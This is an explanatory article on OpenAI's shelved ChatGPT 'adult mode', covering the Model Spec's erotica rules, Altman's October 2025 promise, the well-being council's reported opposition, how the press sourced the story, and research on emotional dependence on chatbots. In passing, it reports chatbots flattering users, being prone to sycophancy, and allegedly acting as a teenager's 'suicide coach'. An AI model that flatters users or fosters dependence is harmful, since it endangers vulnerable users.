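# The OpenAI well-being council's unanimous opposition to ChatGPT's adult mode

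## What OpenAI planned and when

In January 2026 OpenAI's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, a group of outside experts chosen by the company, unanimously opposed its plan to allow erotic conversations in ChatGPT. One member, citing people who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, warned that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI told the council it would go ahead. The Wall Street Journal made the dispute public in mid-March, and The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* summarises its report. About ten days later the Financial Times reported that the plan was on hold indefinitely, which OpenAI confirmed.

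Most reports call the planned setting adult mode, but OpenAI reportedly called it "Citron mode" internally, according to *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026), an AFP story in The Star. In September 2026 the project still had no launch date, and ChatGPT still applied its old restrictions to requests for erotica, according to *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) in the Brazilian newspaper Crítica.

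### ChatGPT's rules on sexual content

OpenAI largely banned mature content for roughly three years after the AI chatbot boom began in 2022, O'Brien (2025) reported for the Associated Press in *Dating chatbot expert*. The details became public in May 2024, when the company released the first draft of its *Model Spec* (2024), a rulebook for its models. OpenAI meant it to guide the researchers and data labellers who prepare the examples from which a model learns. It describes intended behaviour, which can differ from actual behaviour.

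The 2024 draft contained a rule headed "Don't respond with NSFW content". OpenAI defined NSFW ("not safe for work") content as content that would be inappropriate in a professional conversation, such as erotica, extreme gore, slurs and unsolicited profanity. In one example, a user asked for a steamy story about two people having sex on a train, and the correct reply was a one-line refusal. ChatGPT could still answer factual questions, for example by explaining the biology of intercourse. It could also translate, summarise or analyse sexual text that users supplied.

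OpenAI added in the same document that it was exploring whether it could "responsibly provide the ability to generate NSFW content in age-appropriate contexts". This appears to be the earliest public sign of what became adult mode. Joanne Jang, who helped write the Model Spec, explained the sentence in an NPR interview, carried by Michigan Public in *ChatGPT maker OpenAI exploring how to 'responsibly' make AI erotica*. She said the company wanted a conversation about whether erotic text and nude images should always be off limits. She ruled out deepfakes and said OpenAI was not trying to create AI pornography. When asked about images that some might call pornographic, she said it depended on the definition of pornography.

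Outside experts disagreed about the idea from the start. Tiffany Li, a law professor at the University of San Francisco, told NPR that the harm might outweigh the benefit, although she thought abuse through text was less direct and invasive than abuse through images. Renee DiResta of the Stanford Internet Observatory also saw serious risks, but thought it better for people to get legal pornography from a company offering it "with safety in mind" than from open-source models. They worried mostly about harm to third parties, such as the victims of deepfakes and romance scams. Nobody in the NPR report suggested that users might become dependent on the chatbot, which was one of the council's two main objections twenty months later.

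In February 2025 OpenAI loosened its general approach to difficult subjects. It wrote in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) that no idea was inherently off limits for discussion, provided that the model caused no significant harm to the user or others. By then the company was openly considering a "grown-up mode", as The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode"* reported, but it still banned erotica.

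The ban on erotica was still in the edition of 27 October 2025, published thirteen days after the company had publicly promised to lift it. That edition barred erotica in text, audio and images, except in scientific, historical, news, artistic or similar contexts (OpenAI, 2025). It used the train story again but changed the correct answer, so that ChatGPT should decline to be explicit and then write a version that was "non-graphic but still steamy". By late 2025, OpenAI intended ChatGPT to allow sexual tension but not explicit detail, a line that adult mode would have moved for written conversations.

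The October edition also indicates how OpenAI could have relaxed its erotica rule for some users and kept it for others. The company ranks its rules by who can override them. Nobody can override a "root" rule during a conversation, not even OpenAI through its own instructions to the model. The erotica rule is one level lower, at "system", where OpenAI can lift a rule by adding an instruction but users and outside developers cannot. OpenAI gives a user's age as one reason for having this level, so a setting for adults fits it well.

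### From a "sex bot avatar" to a promise of erotica

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had described sexual products as something the company resisted. He was speaking in an interview with the video journalist Cleo Abram, and The Singju Post's transcript, *Sam Altman Shows Me GPT 5… And What's Next* (2025), is dated 8 August 2025. Abram asked for a decision that was best for the world but not for winning. Altman replied that OpenAI could do many things to increase growth or revenue that would conflict with its longer-term aims. When pressed for an example, he said, "We haven't put a sex bot avatar in ChatGPT yet," as The Information quoted the exchange. He also said he was proud of how little such things distracted the company, but admitted that "sometimes we do get tempted", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'*.

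Journalists brought the remark up again in October as evidence of a reversal, which is partly fair. Altman had used the avatar as an example of products that raise use or revenue at the expense of the company's purpose, and erotic text could also be such a product. But an avatar is an animated character, like the flirtatious one that Elon Musk's company xAI had introduced for paying users of its Grok chatbot, and OpenAI never announced a plan to build one.

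In a post on X on 14 October 2025, Altman wrote that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health, which made it less useful and enjoyable for many users who had no such problems. MediaPost's *OpenAI Moves Into Erotica, Behind Age-Gated ChatGPT* quotes him as saying that the company had since been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could safely relax the restrictions in most cases. He said that in December, as OpenAI introduced age limits more fully, it would allow more, "like erotica for verified adults". *Sam Altman says ChatGPT will soon allow erotica for adult users* (Zeff, 2025) quotes that sentence most fully, including the principle Altman cited, to "treat adult users like adults". OpenAI had announced its well-being council only hours before the post.

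The plan depended heavily on the claim about mental health, which some reporters immediately doubted. 404 Media's *ChatGPT's Hail Mary* pointed to the users who had gone through crises in August, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, a personable and often flattering model, with GPT-5. Other critics included the National Center on Sexual Exploitation and the investor Mark Cuban. Cuban doubted that OpenAI could keep minors out and said nobody yet knew how addictive such systems could be.

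Altman answered the next day that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world". He compared the plan to the age limits on R-rated films. He said the company would still forbid content that harmed others and would respond appropriately to users in a mental-health crisis.

OpenAI also had a commercial reason to want the feature. O'Brien wrote that the company, valued at $500 billion, was losing more money than it made, and quoted Zilan Qian, a researcher at Oxford University's China Policy Lab, who expected erotic content to bring in "quick money". Abram Brown of The Information doubted that Altman saw pornography as a lasting source of growth, and predicted that OpenAI would allow erotica while it was convenient and ban it again once politicians applied pressure. The company backed away from the feature before releasing it.

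### What adult mode would have allowed

Adult mode would have let adults have sexually explicit text conversations with ChatGPT. It would not have produced explicit images, audio or video, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, which says a company spokesperson described the distinction as smut rather than pornography. The Decoder describes these limits as applying at launch, so it is unclear whether OpenAI meant to keep them permanently or only to begin with text.

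OpenAI also planned to keep some written content forbidden. It had trouble permitting erotica while blocking scenarios that involved child sexual abuse or a lack of consent. According to Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot*, two people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the company struggled to train models that had previously avoided erotic material, and to remove illegal behaviour such as bestiality or incest from their output.

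Altman's post used the word "verified", and age verification normally means proof of age, such as a document or a face scan. But OpenAI made the launch depend on age prediction, software that estimates from a user's behaviour and account data whether that user is under 18. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's consumer products as its CEO of Applications, told reporters on 11 December 2025 that the company wanted to get better at age prediction before it introduced adult mode. She now expected the feature in the first quarter of 2026 instead of December, as Peters (2025) reported in *ChatGPT's 'adult mode' is expected to debut in Q1 2026*.

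OpenAI began introducing age prediction worldwide in January. In early March it postponed adult mode again, this time without a new date. The newsletter Sources first reported the delay, according to Engadget's *OpenAI is reportedly pushing back the launch of its 'adult mode'*. The company said that other work was a higher priority for more users and that it still believed in "treating adults like adults". In mid-March the Journal still expected a launch in about a month, according to Futurism. On 26 March OpenAI confirmed that adult mode was on hold indefinitely, saying it wanted to do long-term research on erotic chats and emotional attachment before making any product decision.

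### How an erotic chatbot differs from a book or a film

The comparison with R-rated films leaves out that a chatbot responds to its user. An erotic story or video is complete before anyone opens it, has an end, and is the same for everyone. A chatbot bases each reply on the earlier messages, so whatever the user has mentioned (a name, a preference, a bad day at work) can shape what it writes. ChatGPT can also store details about a user and draw on them in later conversations. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Advisers Alarmed as ChatGPT May Soon Let Users Have Erotic Conversations* describes erotic chat with an AI as "not passive" because the system adapts and can mirror emotional cues in real time.

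Much of this adaptation is deliberate. OpenAI's Model Spec allows hints in the conversation or the user's history to override many of ChatGPT's defaults, without an explicit request. In OpenAI's harmless example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate has implicitly asked for some swearing. In an intimate conversation, the same flexibility could let a user gradually turn the chatbot into a particular partner without ever choosing to.

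A person paid to chat online can adapt too, but gets tired, charges for the time and logs off. O'Brien reported that Qian worried about what would happen to real relationships when a mainstream chatbot already prone to sycophancy (agreeing with and flattering the user) was available around the clock for sexually explicit conversation. Qian expected voice and images to follow text.

A chatbot could also be safer than a film in one respect, because it can in principle detect signs of distress, stop the erotic scene and direct the user to help. Altman's assurance about users in crisis depended on ChatGPT doing this reliably.

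Very little of this is specific to erotica. In the same week of October, Altman promised that a coming version of ChatGPT would act like a friend, in a very "human-like" way, for users who wanted that. When OpenAI postponed adult mode in March, it put other work first, including "personality improvements, personalization, and making the experience more proactive", according to the company statement reproduced in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays 'Adult Mode' for ChatGPT*. Shelving adult mode kept explicit sex out of ChatGPT's conversations but did not slow OpenAI's work on the traits that make a chatbot feel like a companion.

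### Timeline

- 14 October 2025: OpenAI announces its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI.
- 14 October 2025, hours later: Altman promises "erotica for verified adults" in December.
- 15 October 2025: Altman defends the plan against critics on X.
- 27 October 2025: OpenAI publishes an edition of the Model Spec that still bars erotica.
- 11 December 2025: Simo says that she expects adult mode in the first quarter of 2026.
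- January 2026: OpenAI begins the worldwide introduction of age prediction.
- January 2026: The council unanimously opposes adult mode.
- Early March 2026: OpenAI postpones adult mode without setting a new date.
- Mid-March 2026: The Wall Street Journal reports the council's opposition.
- 26 March 2026: OpenAI confirms that adult mode is on hold indefinitely.

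## What OpenAI's documents say about the council

OpenAI described the council's purpose in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), published on 2 September, six weeks before it named the members. The post set out 120 days of planned safety work. OpenAI wrote that earlier in the year it had begun to convene experts in youth development, mental health and human-computer interaction (the study of how people use and respond to computers). The experts would help it define and measure well-being, set priorities and design safeguards, such as later versions of ChatGPT's parental controls.

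The council would work alongside the Global Physician Network, a much larger group of more than 250 doctors. Over 90 of them had already contributed to research on how OpenAI's models should behave in conversations about mental health. OpenAI often credits the two groups together, which makes it hard to tell what the council contributed.

### The eight original members

OpenAI then named the council's members on 14 October in its founding announcement, *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025). A June 2026 copy of the page lists only six members, but Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI* lists all eight original members. The later copy omits Sara Johansen and Andrew Przybylski, who are also named in Belanger's *OpenAI unveils “wellness” council; suicide prevention expert not included* (2025), which Ars Technica published on the day of the announcement.

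| Member | Position in October 2025 | Field |
|---|---|---|
| David Bickham | Research director, Digital Wellness Lab, Boston Children's Hospital | Social media and young people's mental health |
| Mathilde Cerioli | Chief scientific officer, everyone.AI, a nonprofit concerned with AI and children | Children's cognitive and emotional development |
| Munmun De Choudhury | Professor of interactive computing, Georgia Tech | Computational study of online technology and mental health |
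| Tracy Dennis-Tiwary | Professor of psychology, Hunter College; co-founder, Arcade Therapeutics | Digital games for mental health |
| Sara Johansen | Founder, Stanford's Digital Mental Health Clinic | Digital mental health |
| David Mohr | Professor, Northwestern University | Technology for preventing and treating depression and anxiety |
| Andrew Przybylski | Professor, University of Oxford | Human behaviour and technology |
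| Robert K. Ross | Former head of The California Endowment, a health foundation | Public health; formerly a paediatrician |

OpenAI had informally consulted many of the council's members before setting it up, and Ross had advised the company's nonprofit commission. OpenAI's biography of him for that role lists senior public health posts in California and work advising two US presidents.

None of the eight specialised in suicide prevention. Belanger put the omission in the headline because a lawsuit had accused ChatGPT of becoming a teenager's "suicide coach" and dozens of suicide-prevention experts had urged OpenAI the month before to consult people with that expertise. The criticism is fair about the members' main fields, although De Choudhury had done related work. In her 2023 study of language models in digital mental health, partly funded by the American Foundation for Suicide Prevention,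 she noted that chatbots offering therapy detected suicidal behaviour only about half the time.

The lawsuit also provides context for the council's best-known warning. The member who spoke of a "sexy suicide coach" in January was probably adapting a phrase the press had been using about ChatGPT for months.

### Members' public views on chatbots

The members were not united in opposition when they joined the council. De Choudhury told The New York Times in April 2025 that human connection was valuable, but that for people without it, a bond with a machine "can be better than not having any connection at all". Johansen had written on LinkedIn that AI had great potential to support mental health but raised new problems of privacy, trust and quality. She wanted companies to apply the lessons of social media's effects on young people to AI companions. Przybylski co-wrote a 2023 study disputing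 that internet access had broadly damaged mental health, and said its findings could be a "reality check" for that debate.

Others were more worried, particularly about children. Cerioli told Le Monde that children whose earliest social contacts were with endlessly accommodating machines might become unable to handle contradiction. On a podcast in 2024, she had also discussed the first reported teenage suicide linked to a chatbot. She said a teenager who confides suicidal thoughts to a friend is more likely to get an adult's help, whereas a chatbot needs specific safeguards to alert the parents. Bickham was interested in how children form one-sided relationships with characters, such as those on Sesame Street, and whether similar bonds with an AI could help children learn from it.

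Dennis-Tiwary and Mohr were both interested in the technology but had doubts about how companies used it. Dennis-Tiwary thought the term "AI psychosis" was unhelpful in most cases, but called the use of unreliable social AI among children and other vulnerable people "of immense ethical concern". Mohr argued in 2017 that apps could help people who could not get to a therapist. In 2024 he told The Wall Street Journal that an AI acting as a therapist was still some way off, because there were "still too many ways it can go off the rails".

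Belanger collected all of these remarks, and none was about erotica. But at least three of the eight council members had publicly emphasised possible benefits or questioned claims of harm, which makes it harder to explain the council's later opposition as the predictable reaction of people hostile to chatbots.

De Choudhury has since co-supervised and helped to write *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a much fuller account of when attachment to a chatbot becomes a problem. The paper defines emotional reliance as turning to an AI for emotional support and regulation, and does not treat this as harmful in itself. It uses "overreliance" for reliance that becomes increasingly intense, compulsive or exclusive, or that reduces a person's autonomy. Five annotators applied these ideas to 114 conversations donated by adult users of the companion apps Character.AI and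 Replika. They found at least one behaviour linked to overreliance in 63.2% of the conversations and observable harm in 10.5%.

The paper is fairly permissive about intimacy. It advises companies to watch for recurring patterns that build on one another, and to match any intervention to the behaviour. It also cautions regulators against treating close relationships with AI as disorders. By this standard, a user's affection for an erotic chatbot would not be enough to show harm. The concern would be use that became compulsive or took the place of other people, which is close to the emotional dependence the council reportedly feared.

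### The council's role and powers

OpenAI wrote in October that the council's role was to "advise us, pose questions and help define" healthy interactions with AI for people of all ages. The role covered ChatGPT and Sora, the company's video generator. OpenAI promised regular check-ins on its approach and recurring meetings on topics such as how AI should behave in sensitive situations and which guardrails would best support users. It did not say how often either would happen.

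The council had met once, in person, the week before the announcement. Members met the teams they would advise, and some of the first discussions were about what well-being is and how ChatGPT might help people. Belanger took these topics as a sign that OpenAI was at first more interested in possible benefits than in new restrictions.

The most important sentence for the later dispute is "We remain responsible for the decisions we make". OpenAI had similarly said in September that it "remains accountable" for its choices. The council was therefore advisory, and the company could reject its advice. Neither announcement gave members binding authority, such as the power to delay a release. When OpenAI told them in January that it would go ahead with adult mode, it broke no published promise to follow their advice. Because OpenAI accepted responsibility for its decisions, it also cannot pass responsibility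 for a harmful product to the experts it consulted.

In September, OpenAI wrote that the council would advise on "product, research, and policy decisions". The October announcement, at least in the copy from June 2026, lacks that phrase and refers more loosely to check-ins on "our approach". Whether to launch adult mode was a product decision, so the September wording is better evidence that OpenAI meant the council to advise on such decisions. However, the September announcement did not promise that OpenAI would ask for advice before every decision.

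### What OpenAI left open

OpenAI has not said in any of its announcements about the council whether members are paid. Belanger wrote that the company had "hired" them, which suggests payment, but OpenAI used the word "assembled". Nguyen and colleagues disclose De Choudhury's place on the council in their conflict-of-interest statement but don't mention money. The statement is a single sentence, so the omission proves little. They acknowledge funding from a Google research award and the Huo Family Foundation for part of the work, and none from OpenAI.

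The announcements don't specify how long members serve, either. At least one original member, De Choudhury, was still serving in November 2026, more than a year after joining. OpenAI describes no chair, voting procedure or method for replacing members.

It is also unclear whether members may speak publicly about their advice. They can evidently publish research on closely related subjects, as De Choudhury has done, and OpenAI has quoted her by name in support of a feature. Neither example shows that a member could publicly criticise an OpenAI plan or reveal what the council had recommended. The public learned of the opposition to adult mode from a newspaper. A confidentiality agreement or ordinary discretion could explain that, but OpenAI has published no terms that would settle the question.

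The evidence is mixed on whether members see plans before OpenAI decides on them. For parental controls, the company asked individual members which controls to build first, so it consulted them while it could still change the design. For adult mode, Altman had promised the feature in a public post three months before the January briefing that The Decoder describes. Members might have heard about it at their first session, held the week before the post, but OpenAI's account of that session does not mention erotica.

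OpenAI also did not commit to responding to the council's advice. It wrote that it would "keep listening, learning, and sharing what comes out of this work", which could be read as a promise of some openness. But it set no schedule for publishing anything, and did not say whether it would disclose advice it had rejected or explain why.

### Features that OpenAI credits to the council

OpenAI is most specific about the council members' advice on parental controls. These controls let a parent link an account to that of a child aged 13 or over, turn off features such as memory, and receive an alert if ChatGPT detects that the child may be in acute distress. Individual members advised on which controls should come first and how to notify parents. According to OpenAI, their feedback also shaped the tone of the alerts, so that parents and teenagers would find them caring and respectful. Members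 gave much of this advice before the council formally existed.

Even with this advice, parents would not always receive an alert when ChatGPT directed a teenager to real-world help after the teenager had expressed an intention to self-harm. Belanger pointed out this limit, citing OpenAI's own resources page.

OpenAI next credited the council's experts on 27 February 2026, about a month after the January meeting. *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) said that the company was working closely with them and with the physician network, and would soon introduce a "trusted contact" feature for adults. The update did not mention adult mode or the council's objections to it.

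OpenAI began rolling out Trusted Contact on 7 May. A user nominates another adult, who has a week to accept. If OpenAI's automated systems detect talk of self-harm that suggests a serious danger, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person. A small team of trained reviewers then examines the case. If they also see signs of serious danger, the contact receives a short message that gives the general reason for concern but no transcript. OpenAI aims to complete the review in under an hour.

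OpenAI says in *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) that the council and the physician network informed the work, and that it also worked closely with the American Psychological Association. De Choudhury, identified as a council member, calls the feature "a step forward to human empowerment". Because a human reviewer checks the case before Trusted Contact sends a message, her support is consistent with the paper she later co-wrote, which argues that automated detection alone should not justify high-stakes interventions.

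The council's part in ChatGPT for Teens is harder to establish. OpenAI launched this version on 18 August 2026 for users who say they are 13 to 17 or whom its software classifies as under 18. ChatGPT must not use romantic language with them, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. Those rules address both the council's main objections to adult mode, but OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) credits only developmental science and unnamed "experts". It also says that the product builds on parental controls, so council members contributed at least indirectly.

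All of this credit comes from OpenAI, which has an interest in showing that it listens to experts. The tone of the parental alerts is the only detail OpenAI identifies as having changed because of the council. The features it credits to the council are all added protections, and it does not say in these posts that the council's advice led it to delay or abandon a product.

### From eight names to six

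The copy of the founding announcement from 16 June 2026 omits Johansen and Przybylski. It still has its original date and calls the people listed the "initial group", with no note that OpenAI has edited the text. OpenAI removed the two names sometime after 14 October 2025. Engadget still described the council as a group of eight in March 2026, which could mean that both were still members or that Engadget was repeating the October figure.

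Neither OpenAI nor either researcher has given a known public explanation. The evidence does not support the guess that the two resigned in protest over adult mode. If every member opposed the plan, as the newspapers reported, opposition alone cannot explain why two names disappeared and six stayed. People also leave advisory panels because they change jobs, lack time or run into an employer's rules on outside work, and OpenAI could have ended the appointments itself. The two probably did leave the council, but even that is inferred from the edited list.

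## What the newspapers reported, and on what basis

Almost everything known about the January meeting comes from one Wall Street Journal article, "OpenAI's Bid to Allow X-Rated Talk Is Freaking Out Its Own Advisers", published on 15–16 March 2026. The Journal's account of the meeting came from unnamed people. Other outlets then summarised the article, and some added to it.

The Journal had mentioned the council's objections a month earlier, in a report on the firing of Ryan Beiermeister, the vice president who led OpenAI's product policy. Newser's *OpenAI Fires VP Who Wasn't on Board With 'Adult Mode'* (2026), a summary dated 11 February, mentions objections from some staff and from members of a "well-being and AI" advisory council. Beiermeister had doubted that OpenAI could reliably block child-exploitation content or keep minors away from adult material. The Journal's sources said that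 the company fired her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false". OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. The March article added that the council's members were unanimous, and gave their reasons.

### The January meeting

In January OpenAI briefed the council on adult mode and said that it would go ahead. The meeting between the advisers and company executives "got heated", according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Abandons ChatGPT's Erotic Mode* (2026). Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot* (2026) quotes the Journal's description of the members as "unanimous—and furious". The members warned that AI-generated erotica could make users unhealthily dependent on ChatGPT emotionally, and that minors would find ways to access it.

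Summaries of the article differ slightly on the order of events. In The Decoder's version, the members objected at the briefing, but OpenAI "had already told" them that it planned to proceed despite their concerns. In Newser's version, they were furious when OpenAI said it was pressing ahead. In both, OpenAI seems to have presented adult mode as already decided. It is unclear whether the members had raised their concerns before January, and therefore whether OpenAI had time to consider their advice before committing itself.

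The Journal also reported that in October Altman promised erotica without first telling his staff. If so, the employees who met the council the week before his post probably could not have consulted it about the announcement, though some may have known that the company was considering the idea.

The members warned that teenagers could get around the safeguards. Engadget wrote that the members' concerns "appear to have been well-founded", because OpenAI's software had at one point mistaken about 12 percent of minors for adults. That figure supports a slightly different worry, that the software could let teenagers in by mistake without their trying to get around it. The members may well have raised both problems, but the summaries attribute only the first to them.

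### Who said "sexy suicide coach"

One council member, whom the Journal did not name, made the remark. *OpenAI's adult mode will reportedly be smutty, not pornographic*, Briefly's summary of The Verge's coverage, also describes the member as unnamed. No later report has identified the speaker, and the members' specialities are too similar to support a guess.

The remark alluded to the deaths of users attached to ChatGPT, but it was a prediction about an unreleased product. It became public through people who described the meeting to a reporter. Such a vivid phrase is easy to remember accurately, but the sentences around it are harder to remember, and no one has published them.

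Some coverage attributes the remark to the whole group. The Decoder's headline attributes the phrase to OpenAI's "advisors", while the article correctly attributes it to one member. IBTimes UK writes that "advisers" cautioned about distressed users having suggestive exchanges with an AI, and that the phrase "has emerged in reporting as a shorthand" for that fear. The reports don't support the conclusion that journalists coined the phrase or that the council adopted it as a joint position, though a reader could easily draw either one. All the members reportedly opposed the plan, but that doesn't mean they all expected an erotic chatbot to encourage suicide.

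### OpenAI's reply to the Journal

An OpenAI spokeswoman distinguished smut from pornography and told the Journal that ChatGPT would encourage users to seek real-world relationships, according to Tangermann, in *Details Emerge About OpenAI's "Adult Mode"*. The company said that its age-prediction software performed to industry standards but that no such system would ever be completely foolproof. It also said that "getting the experience right will take more time".

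These answers address both of the council's warnings. Encouraging real-world relationships responds to the fear of dependence, but the response is thin because OpenAI did not explain how ChatGPT would do this during an erotic conversation. In its answer about age prediction, OpenAI partly conceded the other warning, since a system that is not foolproof will let some minors through.

None of the quoted replies mentions the January meeting. OpenAI did not confirm that the council was unanimous, and is not known to have disputed it. The lack of a known denial makes the account somewhat more credible, because OpenAI would have had good reason to object if it believed a newspaper had seriously misreported its advisers. But companies routinely decline to discuss private meetings, so OpenAI's silence doesn't confirm the account.

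### The Financial Times report

The Financial Times reported on 25 or 26 March that OpenAI had put adult mode on hold indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) dates the report to Wednesday the 25th, while Sriram, writing for Reuters, dates it to Thursday the 26th. Time zones may explain the difference.

An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed the halt, telling the newspaper that the erotic model was "on hold", according to Business Today (2026). The report that employees and investors were worried came from people familiar with the matter. Engadget combined the two in a sentence that could be read to mean OpenAI had also confirmed those concerns. When AFP and TechCrunch asked for more, the company told both that it had "nothing further to add".

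The Journal first reported the council's unanimous opposition. In their summaries of the Financial Times report, AFP, Reuters and Business Today mention employees and investors but not the council. Other outlets combined the two stories. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* describes the halt, the council's opposition and the "sexy suicide coach" remark in one paragraph, and the only newspaper it names is the Financial Times. The Next Web does much the same. Such summaries have led some readers to credit the Financial Times with the council story. Newser and TechCrunch covered both reports in the same week and credited each newspaper correctly.

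As far as the coverage shows, only the Journal established the council's opposition, and the later articles repeat its account. Mistakenly crediting the Financial Times may lead readers to think that two newspapers established it separately.

The word "indefinitely" has also caused some confusion. The Decoder had already used it in mid-March for the postponement announced at the start of that month, when OpenAI withdrew its launch date but still said that adult mode was coming. In late March, OpenAI stopped promising a launch at all. Several outlets then ran headlines saying that the company had dropped or abandoned the feature, although its own statement left a later product decision open.

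### How well supported each claim is

| Claim | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|
| Adult mode is on hold with no release date | OpenAI, on the record |
| OpenAI wants long-term research before deciding | OpenAI, on the record |
| OpenAI told the council in January that it would go ahead | Unnamed people, through the Journal |
| The members were unanimous and furious | Unnamed people, through the Journal |
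| One member spoke of a "sexy suicide coach" | Unnamed people, through the Journal |
| Altman did not warn his staff before the October post | The Journal; its source for this is unclear |
| The council held a vote | Later retellings |
| All eight original members opposed the plan | Later retellings; possible but unproven |
| The council issued a formal or written recommendation | Later retellings |
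| The council asked for binding authority | Later retellings |

The claim about a vote probably came from the word "unanimous". The Decoder opens by saying that the board "reportedly voted unanimously", but two sentences later says that the members "unanimously pushed back", which is closer to the Journal's wording. If everyone who speaks at a meeting objects, a participant might fairly call the group unanimous even if nobody voted. No vote count from January has come to light.

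Engadget wrote that "the group of eight researchers and experts" was reportedly unanimous. Eight people joined the council in October, but the two whose names OpenAI later removed from its list may have left by January, and a member could also have missed the meeting. The opposition may therefore have come from eight people, or from six or seven. "All the members who took part" is a safer description, though it still assumes that the Journal's sources knew what everyone thought.

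The claim that the council's opposition was formal has the least support. *The Internal Schism* (2026), an article on an AI news site, uses the phrase "formal opposition" and attributes it to "documents and insider reports", but identifies no document. The same article includes a table in which the council requests binding oversight and calls a 12 percent error rate unacceptably high. Neither position appears in the more careful summaries of the Journal's article. If the council had asked for binding oversight, its members would have been challenging the terms on which they served as well as adult mode.

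HotNews' *Inside OpenAI's AI Safety Revolt* (2026) claims to have reviewed a leaked report containing a member's written testimony. There are good reasons to disbelieve this claim. The article calls the group the "Trust & Safety Council" and says it includes crisis-intervention specialists, which doesn't match the membership OpenAI announced. It says official details of the feature are scarce, although Altman had publicly announced five months earlier that ChatGPT would allow erotica. Almost all it quotes from the supposed report is the phrase the Journal had just made famous. No minutes or written recommendation from the January meeting are publicly known.

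### Details that moved from one group to another

Some accounts attribute real details to the wrong people. According to The Decoder, the Journal reported that OpenAI employees had also identified the risks of compulsive use, a drift towards more extreme content, and the replacement of real social and romantic relationships. *The Internal Schism* attributes the concerns about extreme content and the loss of human relationships to the council. Da Costa's *OpenAI’s X-Rated Chatbot Plan Triggers Internal Revolt* makes part of the same error, listing "psychological extremity" as a third warning from the council members.

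Da Costa also writes that the council's rebuke "blindsided executives". Tangermann reports instead that Altman's October promise had blindsided many staff members and executives, so Da Costa may have applied the word to the wrong event. Nothing else suggests that the council's objections surprised anyone at OpenAI, and they can't have been much of a surprise if the company had already heard them. Da Costa also misdates the March delay to February.

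The council's members are outside advisers, but AI Productivity, another site that retold the story, calls the council a "safety board" and concludes that "safety teams advise, business teams decide". A reader who takes the members for employees will misjudge their independence and how much they could have known about the product.

Most of these mistakes make the council seem more official or its warnings more extensive than they were, which makes OpenAI's decision to go ahead look more defiant.

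### What the advisers' unanimity can show

Agreement among experts is most informative when they reach their conclusions separately. Suppose, for illustration, that each of eight advisers, judging alone, would oppose a harmful plan 70 percent of the time and a harmless plan 30 percent of the time. If all eight decided independently, they would be nearly 900 times as likely to unanimously oppose a harmful plan as a harmless one. If one decided and the other seven followed, they would be only a little more than twice as likely to do so.

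The council was between these extremes. Its members held different views of chatbots, but in January they heard the same briefing and presumably one another's arguments. A member with only mild doubts might have kept quiet once the meeting became heated, and someone describing it later could have counted that silence as agreement.

OpenAI picked the advisers and had no reason to choose people who would oppose its products on principle, so their opposition is more informative than the predictable opposition of the National Center on Sexual Exploitation. But even a friendly adviser has some reason to be cautious, because they may suffer professionally if their name is attached to a harmful product, while they get little credit if a risky product turns out well.

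Many of the council's members study subjects close to emotional dependence, so their agreement lends more support to that warning than to the warning that minors would get in. None of them specialises in online age verification, although it takes little expertise to expect that teenagers would try to get in.

The reports also don't say exactly what the members agreed on. They might have thought that ChatGPT should never offer erotica, or only that it should not do so until age prediction improved and better research existed. Those positions would have called for different responses from OpenAI. The reason for the reported fury is also unclear. Members could have been angry about the danger to users, or about being told of a decision when they had expected to be consulted. If they were angry about not being consulted, that would reveal a good deal about how OpenAI treated its advisers but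 very little about whether erotic chats are harmful.

### What the leak leaves out

The Journal's sources have not explained why they talked. They could have been council members, employees who disliked the plan, or people with some other quarrel with the company. Their motives don't make the account false, but they probably affected what it includes. Someone who wanted to stop adult mode would have more reason to pass on the members' anger and the most alarming phrase than to mention a concession OpenAI made or a safeguard a member liked.

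The published account includes the council members' objections, but the only reply it reports from the executives is that they intended to proceed. Readers don't know what evidence OpenAI presented about dependence, whether it offered to limit the feature (by capping the length of erotic sessions, for example), or whether any member named conditions under which a launch would be acceptable. They also don't know whether the two sides discussed adult mode again before OpenAI postponed it in early March.

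The members could fill many of these gaps, but none of them is known to have spoken publicly about the meeting.

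## What experiments, surveys and usage data show about emotional dependence

The council's first warning was that AI-generated erotica could make users unhealthily dependent on ChatGPT. Several teams have run experiments on attachment to chatbots since early 2025, and OpenAI took part in one of the largest. In the most informative experiment, a warm chatbot increased people's attachment within a month, while their mental health barely changed on average. But none of these experiments compared erotic conversations with ordinary ones, so they test the warning only indirectly.

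### How a user could become dependent

The case for the warning rests on a series of steps, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

Emotional dependence on a chatbot starts with its availability. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) points out that a companion chatbot answers at any hour, costs little or nothing, and never seems annoyed to hear from the same person again. According to attachment theory, people become attached to a partner they see as safe and reliable. A friend who is asleep, busy or tired of a subject is less reliable in that narrow sense.

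A chatbot that agrees with its users is also more rewarding to talk to. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) explain in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* that developers usually train models on people's reactions to brief, isolated conversations. This may favour warmth and flattery, which are pleasant at first, even though many people use the same model for months.

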